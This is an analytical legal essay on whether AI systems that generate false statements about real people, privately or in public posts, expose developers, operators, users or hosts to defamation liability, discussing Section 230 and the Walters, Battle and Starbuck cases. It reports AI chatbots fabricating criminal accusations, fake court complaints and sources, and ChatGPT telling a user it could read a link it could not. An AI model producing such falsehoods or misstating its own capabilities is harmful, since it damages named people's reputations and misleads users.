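# Is an AI That Posts Publicly a Publisher of Its Own Speech?

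## What it means to publish, and who answers for it

Defamation law lets people claim damages for false statements that injure their reputation. Libel is written defamation, and slander is spoken defamation. Since 2023, a growing number of plaintiffs have brought defamation claims over false statements that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generated as if they were fact. Engineers call such statements hallucinations.

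Suppose a man who wants to hire an accountant asks a chatbot about her, and it falsely replies that she went to prison for stealing from clients. Nobody else sees the reply. Now suppose an AI system running a social network account posts the same claim where anyone can read it. Posting it publicly makes almost no difference to whether the claim legally counts as published. The law is much less settled on who has to answer for it and what they should have done before it went out.

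### What the accountant would have to prove

American defamation law is mostly state law, and its wording varies, but the core is consistent. Lawyers T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson list four elements in *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025): a damaging falsehood stated as fact, its publication to someone other than the plaintiff, fault on the defendant's part, and resulting harm. Readers must also understand the statement to be about the plaintiff.

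The New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions require the plaintiff to prove that the statement is false. A true statement, however cruel, is not defamation. The statement must also be about the plaintiff, which is rarely in dispute when it includes a full name. Search engines and chatbots have complicated this requirement, because a statement that is true of one person can defame another if the two are confused. The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* describes a lawsuit against Microsoft by Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, whom Bing had combined in one short summary with Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist.

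Opinions are mostly safe from defamation claims. "She is the worst accountant in the city" is an opinion that no witness could prove false, whereas "She went to prison for theft" can be checked against court records. The hard cases are opinions that hint at facts the reader cannot see, such as "If you knew what I know about her books, you would never hire her." CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a chapter of an open casebook for law students, gives the usual rule that an opinion supports a defamation claim only if a reader could reasonably take it to imply undisclosed defamatory facts. Chatbots tend to write like reference books, which makes their sentences more likely to be treated as statements of fact.

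Under the old common law, a publisher was liable for a false and defamatory statement however careful he had been. The U.S. Supreme Court changed this in two steps. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), it required public officials to prove "actual malice", a rule it soon extended to public figures in general. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; spite is not required. In 1974 the Court ruled out liability without fault in cases brought by private plaintiffs as well. In most states an ordinary person must now show at least negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. Our accountant would have to prove negligence, while a senator suing over the same sentence would have to prove actual malice.

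Both tests look at what somebody knew or did, and the law does not treat a language model as a person. In *Libel by Chatbot*, Browning (2026), a retired Texas appeals judge, asks whether rules that presuppose a human speaker with a human state of mind can apply at all. Funk and Anderson's answer is more practical. They would examine whether the company was reckless in designing, training or deploying the model, or failed to correct a false statement after a complaint. Courts seem likelier to take this path, since they already judge companies by what their people know. People at an AI company know that their model sometimes invents things about real people, but they usually know nothing about a particular sentence when the model posts it. Whether the general knowledge is enough remains a hard question, and much of the litigation depends on it.

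Harm is the last element. At common law some plaintiffs had to prove they had lost money ("special damages"), while judges presumed harm from the most serious accusations, such as accusations of crime. Since 1974 a plaintiff who proves only negligence must also prove actual injury, at least where the statement touches a matter of public concern. Audience size begins to matter here. If the man with the chatbot disbelieves the reply and hires the accountant anyway, she has lost little, which is roughly what defeated the plaintiff in *Walters v. OpenAI*. If ten thousand people read the post, some of them are probably her clients, and she could lose their business.

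### One reader is enough

In everyday speech, to publish something is to put it before the public. In defamation law, the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the common law, describes "publication" as "a word of art" that covers any communication to a third person, meaning anyone other than the speaker and the person the statement is about. A letter to one employer is therefore a publication. If the accountant asks the chatbot about herself and reads the falsehood alone, there is no publication, because no third person has read it. When the man asks about her, he is the third person, and the falsehood is published once he reads the reply.

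The communication need not be deliberate either. In *LaMon v. City of Westport* (1986), a Washington State court held that any act which intentionally or negligently communicates defamatory matter to a third party is a publication. The dispute concerned a file in a public library, and the judges treated its placement there as publication only on the assumption that somebody learned what was in it. A public shelf does not suffice without a reader. By the same reasoning, the private reply that one man read is a publication, while a public post that nobody ever opened would in principle not be one. (In practice a plaintiff will seldom have trouble finding one reader of a public post.)

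The Restatement distinguishes publication from "publicity", which a plaintiff must show when suing over the exposure of private facts. Publicity means communication to the public at large, or to so many people that the matter is bound to become public knowledge. The number of people a statement reaches can therefore decide a privacy claim, whereas in defamation it bears on the damage and perhaps on fault.

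### Booksellers, CompuServe and Prodigy

Whoever repeats a defamatory statement is as liable as the person who first made it. A newspaper that prints a reader's libellous letter is liable for it, and "people are saying" is no defence. Taken literally, this rule would also make the van driver, the newsagent and the librarian liable, so courts distinguish publishers from distributors. A publisher writes or chooses what goes out and is liable for it as if it were their own statement. A distributor passes on other people's statements and is liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the statements were defamatory.

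The constitutional basis for that protection is an obscenity case, *Smith v. California* (1959). According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, Eleazer Smith, a 72-year-old Los Angeles bookseller, received a 30-day jail sentence in 1956 for selling *Sweeter Than Life*, a pulp novel he had never read. The city ordinance punished him for having an obscene book in his shop whether or not he knew what was in it. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Brennan reasoned that a bookseller who faces jail for any obscene book will stock only the books he has inspected, and since no one can inspect very many, the public would lose lawful books along with unlawful ones. The state had compared its ordinance to food and drug laws, which hold sellers strictly liable for impure goods. Brennan accepted that grocers may be held strictly liable for the food they sell, but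 held that the Constitution forbids holding booksellers strictly liable for obscene books. He left open whether a state might in some circumstances require a bookseller to investigate further.

Thirty-two years later, a court had to decide whether a computer network was more like the bookseller or the newspaper. CompuServe sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources, including a Journalism Forum that an independent company managed for it. The forum carried *Rumorville*, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism produced by another firm. In April 1990, *Rumorville* allegedly called a rival, Skuttlebut, a "new start-up scam" and reported that one of its developers had lost his previous job. The developers sued CompuServe too. In *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York gave judgment for CompuServe without a trial. *Rumorville*'s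 makers uploaded each issue straight into CompuServe's computers, and subscribers could read it at once, so CompuServe had no chance to check it first. Judge Leisure likened the service to an electronic, for-profit library and applied the bookseller's standard, under which CompuServe could be liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the statements.

Leisure held that the knowledge that counts for a distributor is knowledge of the statement itself, which matters a good deal for AI. The plaintiffs argued that CompuServe had heard claims that people connected with Skuttlebut might be hacking into *Rumorville*. Leisure found this irrelevant because knowing of the alleged hacking was not the same as having notice that the newsletter contained accusations of hacking.

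Prodigy, a competitor of CompuServe with at least two million subscribers, marketed itself as the family service. It told the press that it exercised editorial control over its bulletin boards and likened itself to a newspaper. It issued content guidelines, ran software that screened every posting for offensive language, and contracted with "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. On its "Money Talk" board, an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of "100% criminal fraud" and called it a cult of brokers who lie for a living. Stratton Oakmont, the firm that Jordan Belfort ran and *The Wolf of Wall Street* later dramatised (Quartz, 2026), sued Prodigy.

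In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Prodigy argued that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. That argument had worked for CompuServe, but the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court despite its name, rejected it. Justice Ain agreed that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops and libraries, but held that Prodigy was a publisher because of its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control". According to Internet Library's summary of the ruling, Prodigy was exposed to liability as a publisher even though its screening was by no means comprehensive. The court also found that the Board Leader for Money Talk was Prodigy's agent, despite a contract to the contrary, because the degree of control Prodigy kept over him mattered more than the label.

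The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995) that Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to overturn the ruling. The judge let the ruling stand. A service that tried to remove the worst of its users' posts was therefore responsible for whatever it missed, while one that ignored them had a bookseller's protection.

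### What Congress did about it

Representative Christopher Cox told the House in August 1995 that the ruling against Prodigy in *Stratton Oakmont* was "backward", and argued that internet companies should do everything possible to help customers control what came into their homes. He and Representative Ron Wyden offered an amendment that became Section 230 of the Communications Act in February 1996. The conference report lists overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes (reproduced in *47 USC 230's Legislative History*, on Eric Goldman's blog). Cox later wrote in *Section 230*, for the Center for Growth and Opportunity, that the case had created a "perverse incentive" for platforms to adopt an "anything goes" policy.

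Section 230 has two main parts. One protects a service that removes material in good faith because it finds the material objectionable. The other, which has become far more important, is a sentence in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. It bars courts from treating anyone who provides or uses an online service "as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." An information content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) summarizes the case law as a three-part test. The protection applies only if the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the plaintiff seeks to hold it liable as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information.

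Read narrowly, the sentence only undoes *Stratton Oakmont* and leaves the bookseller's duty in place, so a service with notice of a libel would still have to act. Kenneth Zeran argued for that reading in court. In 1995 an unknown person posted an advertisement on America Online for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran received threatening calls and complained. The company took the advertisement down, but a similar one appeared. He sued for negligence, arguing that America Online had notice and was liable as a distributor. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) a federal appeals court rejected this argument. It treated distributor liability as a kind of publisher liability, which Section 230 barred, and other appeals courts largely followed. American law therefore went further than *Cubby*, because a host that knows about a user's libel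 and leaves it up is generally immune, while a bookshop would not be.

Section 230's protection has critics in both parties. In December 2025, ten U.S. senators introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* to repeal it. For AI, the difficulty is the word "another". A newsletter firm wrote *Rumorville*, and an anonymous subscriber wrote the Money Talk posts. The most contested question in this field is whether a company whose own model composes the sentence can point to "another" author.

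### Four parties

Up to four parties could be sued over a sentence an AI writes. The developer trains the model or builds the AI product. The operator runs the particular account or agent and sets its instructions. The user types the prompt that leads to the sentence. The host stores the post and shows it to readers. One company can have several of these roles. In an ordinary chatbot conversation, the developer is usually also the operator, and there is effectively no separate host. When a hobbyist connects a company's model to an account on somebody else's website, all four may be separate parties who don't know one another.

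Joseph Meadows, a defamation lawyer interviewed by The Daily Record, thinks that developers, platforms and anyone who uses AI to communicate could each face a claim, and that a lot will depend on how much a human helped produce the words. A person who lightly edits the output and posts it under their own name is plainly a publisher. When the process is fully automated, Meadows suggests looking to the developers and asking what they knew, or should have known, when they designed the system. Another lawyer, Benjamin Siders, compares the developer to a tiger's keeper, who is responsible for the cage even though the tiger did the harm.

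The older cases only partly fit these four. The host is much like CompuServe, and Section 230 protects it for other people's posts. The operator resembles Prodigy in that it chose how much control to exercise, though Prodigy's choice concerned words its subscribers had written. The developer is harder to place. Like CompuServe, it never saw the sentence before it went out, but it can't blame an outside publication such as *Rumorville*, only the user's prompt and the millions of writers whose text went into the model's training.

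### From the private window to the public page

A public post differs from a private chatbot reply most obviously in its audience. This matters mainly because more readers can mean more harm, as more people may believe the statement and act on it. A chatbot user can also make a private reply public by posting a screenshot, but he then republishes the statement and may have to answer for it himself.

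If the law is to find fault anywhere, I think who decided to publish matters more. The word "I" would also be out of place in a courtroom, because no one at the developer chooses to send a given reply to a given user, who asked for it and gets it in seconds.

Somebody set up the AI's public account, gave it permission to post, and decided whether a person would review each post before it went out. That last decision is the closest thing to an editor's choice, and a court can examine it for negligence without determining the AI's intent.

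A chatbot's reply stays in one user's chat history, and the next person to ask may get a different answer or the same error in new words. A post stays public until someone removes it, so the operator can learn that it is false while people are still reading it. Under the single publication rule, an internet article counts as one publication however many people read it, and the time limit for suing starts when it is posted. In *Petro-Lubricant Testing Laboratories, Inc. v. Adelman*, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a material and substantive change to the defamatory content restarts the time limit. The single publication rule suits a post better than a chatbot, which composes a new text for every person who asks.

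Readers of the two texts also see different warnings. A chatbot user has usually accepted terms of use and sees an on-screen notice about possible mistakes, and OpenAI relied on such warnings in *Walters*. Someone scrolling past a post has not accepted any terms from its operator. The account may be labeled as automated, or it may have a human-sounding name and no label. Any label is lost once another user copies the sentence elsewhere.

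## Walters v. OpenAI: a false answer with one reader

Mark Walters hosts two syndicated American radio shows and calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights." In June 2023 he sued OpenAI over a false accusation that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had given to one person, a journalist and old friend of his. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the suit as the first libel case against an AI developer over a hallucination. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, a trial court in Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. Her decision does not bind other courts, but more than a year later the lawyers Pope and Levine-Patton (2026), in *When ChatGPT Lies*, still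 called it the most developed decision on AI defamation.

### Ninety minutes with ChatGPT

Frederick Riehl edits AmmoLand.com, a gun-rights news site, and in 2023 he sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, an advocacy group. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued Robert Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington State, over his office's investigation of it. Riehl already had a copy of the complaint and a press release about it when he asked ChatGPT for a summary.

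OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange. Riehl first pasted in passages from the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then opened a new chat and gave it only a web link. The version he was using had no internet connection, and it replied that it could not open documents. Riehl sent the link again, and this time ChatGPT produced a summary of an embezzlement case against an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. He asked again whether it could read the link, and it answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), ChatGPT then supplied the full text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a case that does not exist. (Alan Gottlieb is the foundation's founder.) Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer,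 and nobody had accused him of stealing from it.

Riehl looked up the case number and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. He then called Gottlieb, who told him the whole thing was made up. This took about an hour and a half, and Riehl never ran a story. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts, and neither could get ChatGPT to repeat the accusation.

### Why OpenAI won

Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds: the output did not carry a defamatory meaning, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover. Each was enough on its own to end the case. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) quotes her on the first: "This alone is sufficient to require summary judgment in favor of OpenAI."

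In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if readers could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. This rule mostly protects jokes. AEI cites the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim against *Hustler* magazine over an obscene parody because the jury thought no reasonable reader would take it as fact. ChatGPT's summary of a lawsuit was not a joke and did not look like one, so OpenAI had to rely on the summary's context to argue that readers would not take it as fact.

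Cason accepted that argument. She asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have concluded, so she could consider everything he knew. He had accepted terms of use saying that output might be wrong about real people, and the warning also appeared under the text box throughout the chat. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link and, later, that its information stopped in September 2021, well before the foundation sued. Riehl also knew from earlier use that it sometimes gave "flat-out fictional" answers. According to the ABA Journal, OpenAI's expert testified that the output contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags".

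Whether Riehl believed the output is less clear than summaries of the case tend to suggest. Walters pointed out that Riehl called it "very convincing" in his deposition and testified that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point." Riehl also doubted ChatGPT's statement that it had no internet access, because it then seemed to have read the document. According to Walters, Riehl did not know the accusation was false until he spoke to Gottlieb. OpenAI answered that Riehl knew at once that the summary did not match the complaint in front of him, and knew that Walters had never run the foundation's finances.

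Cason's test seems to have made this dispute less important. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that her standard gives the reasonable reader "time for reflection". The order, as excerpted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog, says that a user like Riehl would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it". Riehl suspected his friend for a while before he checked, but on this reasoning his suspicion does not turn the output into a statement of fact.

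**Was OpenAI negligent?** Georgia judges a publisher by what a reasonable publisher in its position would have done, using the skill normal in its profession. Plaintiffs usually need an expert to establish that standard, and only OpenAI had one. Its expert, Christopher Jules White, reported that OpenAI trained its models on enormous amounts of data and refined them with human feedback, that every major language model still hallucinated, and that nobody could feasibly check each answer for accuracy because the model writes it within seconds of the question. Walters did not try to rebut him. Walters asserted in his brief that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although OpenAI's brief has a section denying it.

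Cason found that Walters had not shown what a careful publisher would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. She found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, citing its "industry-leading" work on reducing errors and its repeated warnings. Walters's remaining argument was that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it invents things. Cason rejected this as a form of strict liability, because it would make a developer liable for any mistaken output however much care it had taken.

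A better-prepared plaintiff might do better on this point. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) wrote *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* for a New York University clinic that supported neither side. They urged the judge to ask whether OpenAI could have used a different design that would have prevented the falsehood, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025). An obvious candidate here is a chatbot that keeps refusing to summarize a document it can't open, but Walters offered no evidence about any such design. According to Goldman's blog, later plaintiffs face a difficulty because a market leader more or less sets the industry standard by which a court will judge it.

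Judge Cason held that Walters, whose show draws 1.2 million listeners per quarter-hour segment, was at least a "limited-purpose" public figure. Such a person has joined a particular public debate and must prove actual malice when suing over statements connected with it. Walters objected that nobody was debating embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT invented the allegation, and that a defendant can't create a controversy and then use it as a defence. But Cason considered the wider debate over gun rights, in which Walters was plainly prominent.

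To prove malice, Walters relied on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT made things up and on chief executive Sam Altman's remark that he probably trusted its answers "the least of anybody on Earth." Walters called this reckless disregard for the truth. But Cason required awareness that this particular output was probably false, and there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the output before Riehl read it. The judge in CompuServe's case had taken the same view of what a distributor must know. Walters complained that the rule lets a company "unleash this machine on the public with impunity" because no person is involved. He has a point about public figures, since a company that doesn't review its model's output will rarely have the required knowledge until somebody complains.

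Walters admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him. OpenAI also produced text messages in which he celebrated the "massive publicity" from the lawsuit. Walters argued that the law presumes harm from a false accusation of crime, but Cason held that his admission rebutted any presumption. Walters could not recover punitive damages either, because he had not shown actual malice and had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia requires first. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the order, treats the lack of recoverable damages as an independent ground for judgment.

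The summary judgment order appears to leave open whether there was any publication, the question that matters most for who counts as a publisher. OpenAI (2023) had argued in an earlier motion that "there was no publication". The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) rejected that motion without giving reasons. At summary judgment, OpenAI moved the point to a footnote and told the judge she need not decide it. Bar and Bench reported that she nevertheless found the publication requirement unmet because Riehl had not passed the output on. That would be odd, since one reader is enough for publication, and neither Loeb & Loeb nor Goldman's blog lists such a finding among her grounds. Pope and Levine-Patton consider it unresolved whether the platform, the user or no one publishes a chatbot's reply.

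### The quarrel over disclaimers

Walters compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story with "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". He argued that libel law would look very different if a few disclaimers were enough to avoid liability. In the accusation itself, ChatGPT named a man, stated his job and accused him of crimes without any hedge. The only warning applied equally to everything ChatGPT writes, so it did not help a reader tell the false sentences from the true ones.

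OpenAI cited cases in which cautious wording had protected a defendant from liability. Walters argued that in each case the caution was part of the statement itself, as when a litigant gave its opinion of a lawsuit or an investor predicted that an audit "should prove" fraud. He also cited *Smith v. Stewart*, a Georgia decision holding that the label "fiction" does not protect a novel if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing real events. Walters's argument is the best one against the ruling, and it doesn't depend on sympathy for him. Goldman's blog calls the lawsuit "terrible" but still observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, suits like this are moot.

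AEI defends the outcome by pointing to the incentives it creates. Companies that want the protection have to warn users repeatedly and work to reduce errors, and journalists who repeat a chatbot's claims without checking them risk liability. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility when the model's output reaches the public only through a trained reporter.

The ruling is also narrower than critics fear, at least in the passages that commentators quote. Cason relied on the fact that the reader had used ChatGPT for months, had caught it making things up before, and had seen it respond minutes earlier that it couldn't open the document. She did not say that a disclaimer under the text box excuses anything the model writes. Pope and Levine-Patton read her more broadly. They think she treated the disclaimer as an effective answer to any claim that reasonable readers take the output as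 fact, and the next defendant will argue for their reading. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that disclaimers will keep their force as people come to trust AI more and check it less. A Munich court has already rejected the argument that users can check for themselves, in a case about Google's AI-written search summaries.

### Battle v. Microsoft

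Jeffery Battle, the aerospace educator whom Bing had merged with a convicted terrorist, sued Microsoft in a federal court in Maryland on 7 July 2023, a month after Walters filed. His complaint, filed without a lawyer, covered both Microsoft's search engine and its chatbot, Copilot. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on a law blog that tracks these cases, counted nine American suits over AI output by June 2026 and distinguished Battle's from those alleging that the AI had made things up entirely.

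No judge has decided whether Microsoft defamed Battle. Microsoft's services agreement sends disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury, and Battle had held a Microsoft account since December 2003. Microsoft's records also showed that he accepted updated terms on 12 October 2023, three months after he sued. He objected that the company was introducing new arbitration terms after the event. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland found no evidence of misconduct. It held that the arbitration clause covered any claim "concerning the Services", including Bing and Copilot, and on 23 October 2024 it paused the case for arbitration.

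In *Walters*, OpenAI's terms counted against the plaintiff because the reader had accepted them, whereas in *Battle* the plaintiff himself had accepted Microsoft's terms, for reasons unrelated to Bing's later output about him. People who have an account with the company whose AI defames them may face the same obstacle, depending on how the terms define a dispute, and it makes no obvious difference whether the statement appeared in a private chat or on a public page.

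### The same accusation as a public post

Judge Cason ruled on a private chat and did not consider a public post. The following analysis of how her reasoning would apply to a public post is not part of her ruling. Suppose an AI-run account on a social network had posted that Gottlieb was suing Walters for embezzlement.

A public post would lack most of what persuaded her on the first ground. Readers would see the accusation without the conversation that produced it, so they would not know that the model had failed to open a document or that its information stopped in 2021. The operator could label the account as automated, but the court in *Smith v. Stewart* refused to treat that sort of general label as decisive. Riehl had the real complaint to hand, knew Walters personally and sat on the board of the organization supposedly robbed. Few followers of a social media account could check the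 story so easily, and most wouldn't try. OpenAI's cases on disbelief concerned statements that no recipient believed, so a few sceptics in a large audience would not be enough to defeat the claim.

A negligence claim over a public post would be harder for the defendant to defeat. White's point about feasibility assumed a user waiting for an answer. Nobody is waiting for a post, so the operator can hold it while someone checks it. The developer could still point to its work on reducing errors, but the warnings that Cason counted as part of reasonable care would not have reached the post's readers. A plaintiff would still need evidence of what careful operators do, and Walters lost partly because he had none.

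The actual malice analysis would change least, and if nobody reviewed the post, a public figure such as Walters would probably lose again. An ordinary person would have an easier case, needing to prove only negligence to show fault. Under the Georgia rule that Walters cited, a defendant can't make someone a public figure by inventing a controversy, so our accountant would remain a private person however far the post spread.

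If an AI posted the falsehood publicly, harm would no longer be almost automatically ruled out, but the plaintiff would still have to show it. Pope and Levine-Patton advise plaintiffs to collect evidence that people saw the statement, believed it and acted on it, such as lost business or withdrawn invitations. In English law, the Defamation Act 2013 sets a similar hurdle at the start of the case by requiring serious harm to reputation. Tedone thinks a claim like Walters's would struggle there too, and that the real test will come with falsehoods that spread more widely.

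A larger audience can also work against the plaintiff. Walters argued that a statement made to a single subscriber was not a matter of public concern, which would have let him claim presumed damages without proving actual malice. He conceded that the case would be different if OpenAI had published widely about real events of public concern. Someone suing over a public post may therefore find it harder to recover without proof of actual losses, though such losses may be easier to prove.

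Walters's reasons for not requesting a retraction also would not apply to a post that is still up. He had called the request pointless because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could hardly retract a finished chat. Asking a company to remove a post also notifies it that a specific statement is false, and such notice was one reason a Delaware court distinguished *Walters* in *Starbuck v. Google*.

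## Starbuck v. Google: what changes once the company has been warned

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns on social media against corporate diversity programmes, says he repeatedly warned Google that its AI was generating false statements about him, and that it then generated 22 more. Mark Walters failed to show actual malice by OpenAI because nobody there knew of the false output before its one reader saw it. Starbuck, by contrast, says Google's legal department already had two letters from him.

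On 24 July 2026, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss. Such a motion asks a judge to end a lawsuit before the two sides have exchanged evidence, and the judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Delaware requires less of plaintiffs at this stage than federal courts do, because their success only has to be "reasonably conceivable" rather than plausible. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the law scholars Volokh and Bambauer (2026), calls the state's pleading rules unusually permissive. The facts below are therefore Starbuck's allegations, which nobody has tested yet.

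### Two posts, two letters and 22 outputs

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's first chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) names the man as Richard Spencer. When prompted, Bard also produced arguments for executing Starbuck. On 13 December he posted about it on X and asked for a correction, tagging Google's corporate account, its chief executive Sundar Pichai and its chief scientist Jeff Dean. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day.

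Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini, on 8 February 2024. Two weeks later Starbuck complained on X again, this time tagging Jack Krawczyk, a senior director in Google's AI divisions. Krawczyk then followed Starbuck's account. On 24 February Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help Starbuck without success and had resigned the day before.

The complaint is vague about the next seventeen months. Starbuck then sent Google two letters, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both. The 22 outputs he is suing over run from 14 August, two days after the second letter, to 17 October. Five came on 14 August alone, including one saying he had been accused of raping a minor. Four of the 22 placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Others gave him a criminal record and an ex-wife who does not exist, and the last said he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded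 guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck says the AI also invented its sources. Google has not argued that any of the 22 statements is true.

Starbuck sued Google on 22 October 2025 for at least $15 million. In April he had sued Meta, whose chatbot had also falsely put him at the Capitol riot. They settled in August without a ruling on any of the questions here, and Starbuck went on to advise Meta on bias in its AI.

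### Who read them

Google asked Judge Adams to dismiss the case because Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication or actual malice. Volokh and Bambauer think Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content, but Google didn't raise that defense, so the judge had no reason to say whether she agrees.

On publication, Google objected that Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs or in what circumstances. It also argued that he had "himself elicited at least some" of them, according to its motion as quoted in Mind Matters (2025). This is a serious point, because a falsehood that only its subject reads is not published. When the suit was filed, a Google spokesman had similarly told reporters that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot into saying something misleading, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

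Starbuck could point to two strangers, one of whom believed he had taken part in the riot. The other was a woman whose mothers' group was discussing whether to support his business causes when a member pulled up a Google AI "biography" of him that mentioned assault allegations. She asked him, "is it true you had all those women accuse you?" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, 2025). He also alleged that his children and colleagues had received the outputs, and that false statements about him had reached 2,843,917 unique users.

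That last number came from Google's AI. Google replied that Starbuck could not spend most of his complaint describing an AI that makes things up about him and then ask the court to trust its number. Adams let the number stand because rejecting it would have meant drawing an inference in Google's favour. She thought it was at least possible that the system tracks the users it gives information to, that it had counted correctly, and that Starbuck had not manipulated it into the answer.

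The 2.8 million users had supposedly received something false about Starbuck, but not necessarily any of the 22 statements in the lawsuit. Adams also inferred that at least some of the users had received those statements, while accepting that Starbuck may find this hard to prove.

The number looks like very weak evidence. A language model does not learn from its training how many people later read a particular claim, and unless Google had connected the chatbot to usage records, it had no way to count them. An exact seven-digit figure is the sort of detail that models fabricate. Google's own logs could settle this, and Starbuck can now ask for them. The two strangers may also be hard to use as evidence. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that they would have to be named and questioned, and called that "probably our problem at that stage".

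### Does a public post need a known reader?

Adams rejected Google's demand for detail partly because it would require plaintiffs suing over a mass publication to describe how thousands or millions of individual people came to read it. In a footnote, she cited the Fourth Circuit's *Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc.* (2024) for the rule that courts presume publication when an article appears in a circulated periodical, and the plaintiff need not plead that anyone read it.

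That rule did not help Fernandez himself. He had sued over a report about him sent to a property management company, and there was no evidence that anyone there had read or understood the part he complained of. The federal appeals court held that he had not shown the concrete injury he needed to sue in federal court. The distinction is sensible, because a magazine has many readers and it would be absurd to suppose that all of them skipped the page, whereas a report sent to one client may well go unread.

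A chatbot's output is closer to the report. Each of the 22 statements answered a separate query, possibly Starbuck's own, which is why he needed the 2.8 million figure. A post on an account with a substantial following is closer to the magazine, since the same words go to everyone and the host often displays a count of views. Adams also cited *Hamblin v. Wilson County*, in which a federal judge in Tennessee let a defamation claim proceed on the allegation that the false statements had been broadcast on social media.

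Her footnote concerns periodicals, though, and she did not extend it to AI accounts. The presumption would be shaky for a new account with no followers, where a court might well require proof that someone had read the post, as the Washington court did with the library file in *LaMon*. Google's argument about elicitation would have little force against a post that an AI system made without a prompt from the person it defames.

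### Bringing malice home

Courts look for a company's actual malice in its people. Under the rule Adams applied, the required state of mind must be "brought home" to the person or persons responsible for the publication, so it isn't enough that somebody in the organization knew the truth. At a newspaper, the people responsible are usually a reporter and an editor, but at an AI company nobody chose the sentence. Defence lawyers have built an argument on that difference. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* suggests that hallucinations cannot meet the test because they do not result from human choice.

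A warning gives the plaintiff a way around this argument, because it shifts attention from how the model composed the sentence to what the staff did after they learned of the problem. Plaintiffs may prove malice from circumstances, and Adams listed several kinds of evidence that courts accept, including a defendant's refusal to acknowledge an error it knows of or to retract a false statement. (At trial the proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Google suggested that the complaint already had to meet it, and she corrected this.)

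She set out one way Starbuck might succeed. The letters might have identified the same 22 falsehoods and reached the people who police the AI's output. Those people might then have done nothing, although they could have acted, while the system went on generating the statements for other users. At this stage, Delaware requires only that these steps be possible.

The first step is the doubtful one. Both letters were written before any of the 22 outputs appeared, so at most they described earlier versions of the same claims. Adams did not know what was in them, because neither side had given her copies. If the letters mentioned the riot story, Google's staff had been told about a specific falsehood, and the AI generated it again on 15, 20, 21 and 27 August. If they contained only general complaints, the shooting story of October was new to everyone at Google.

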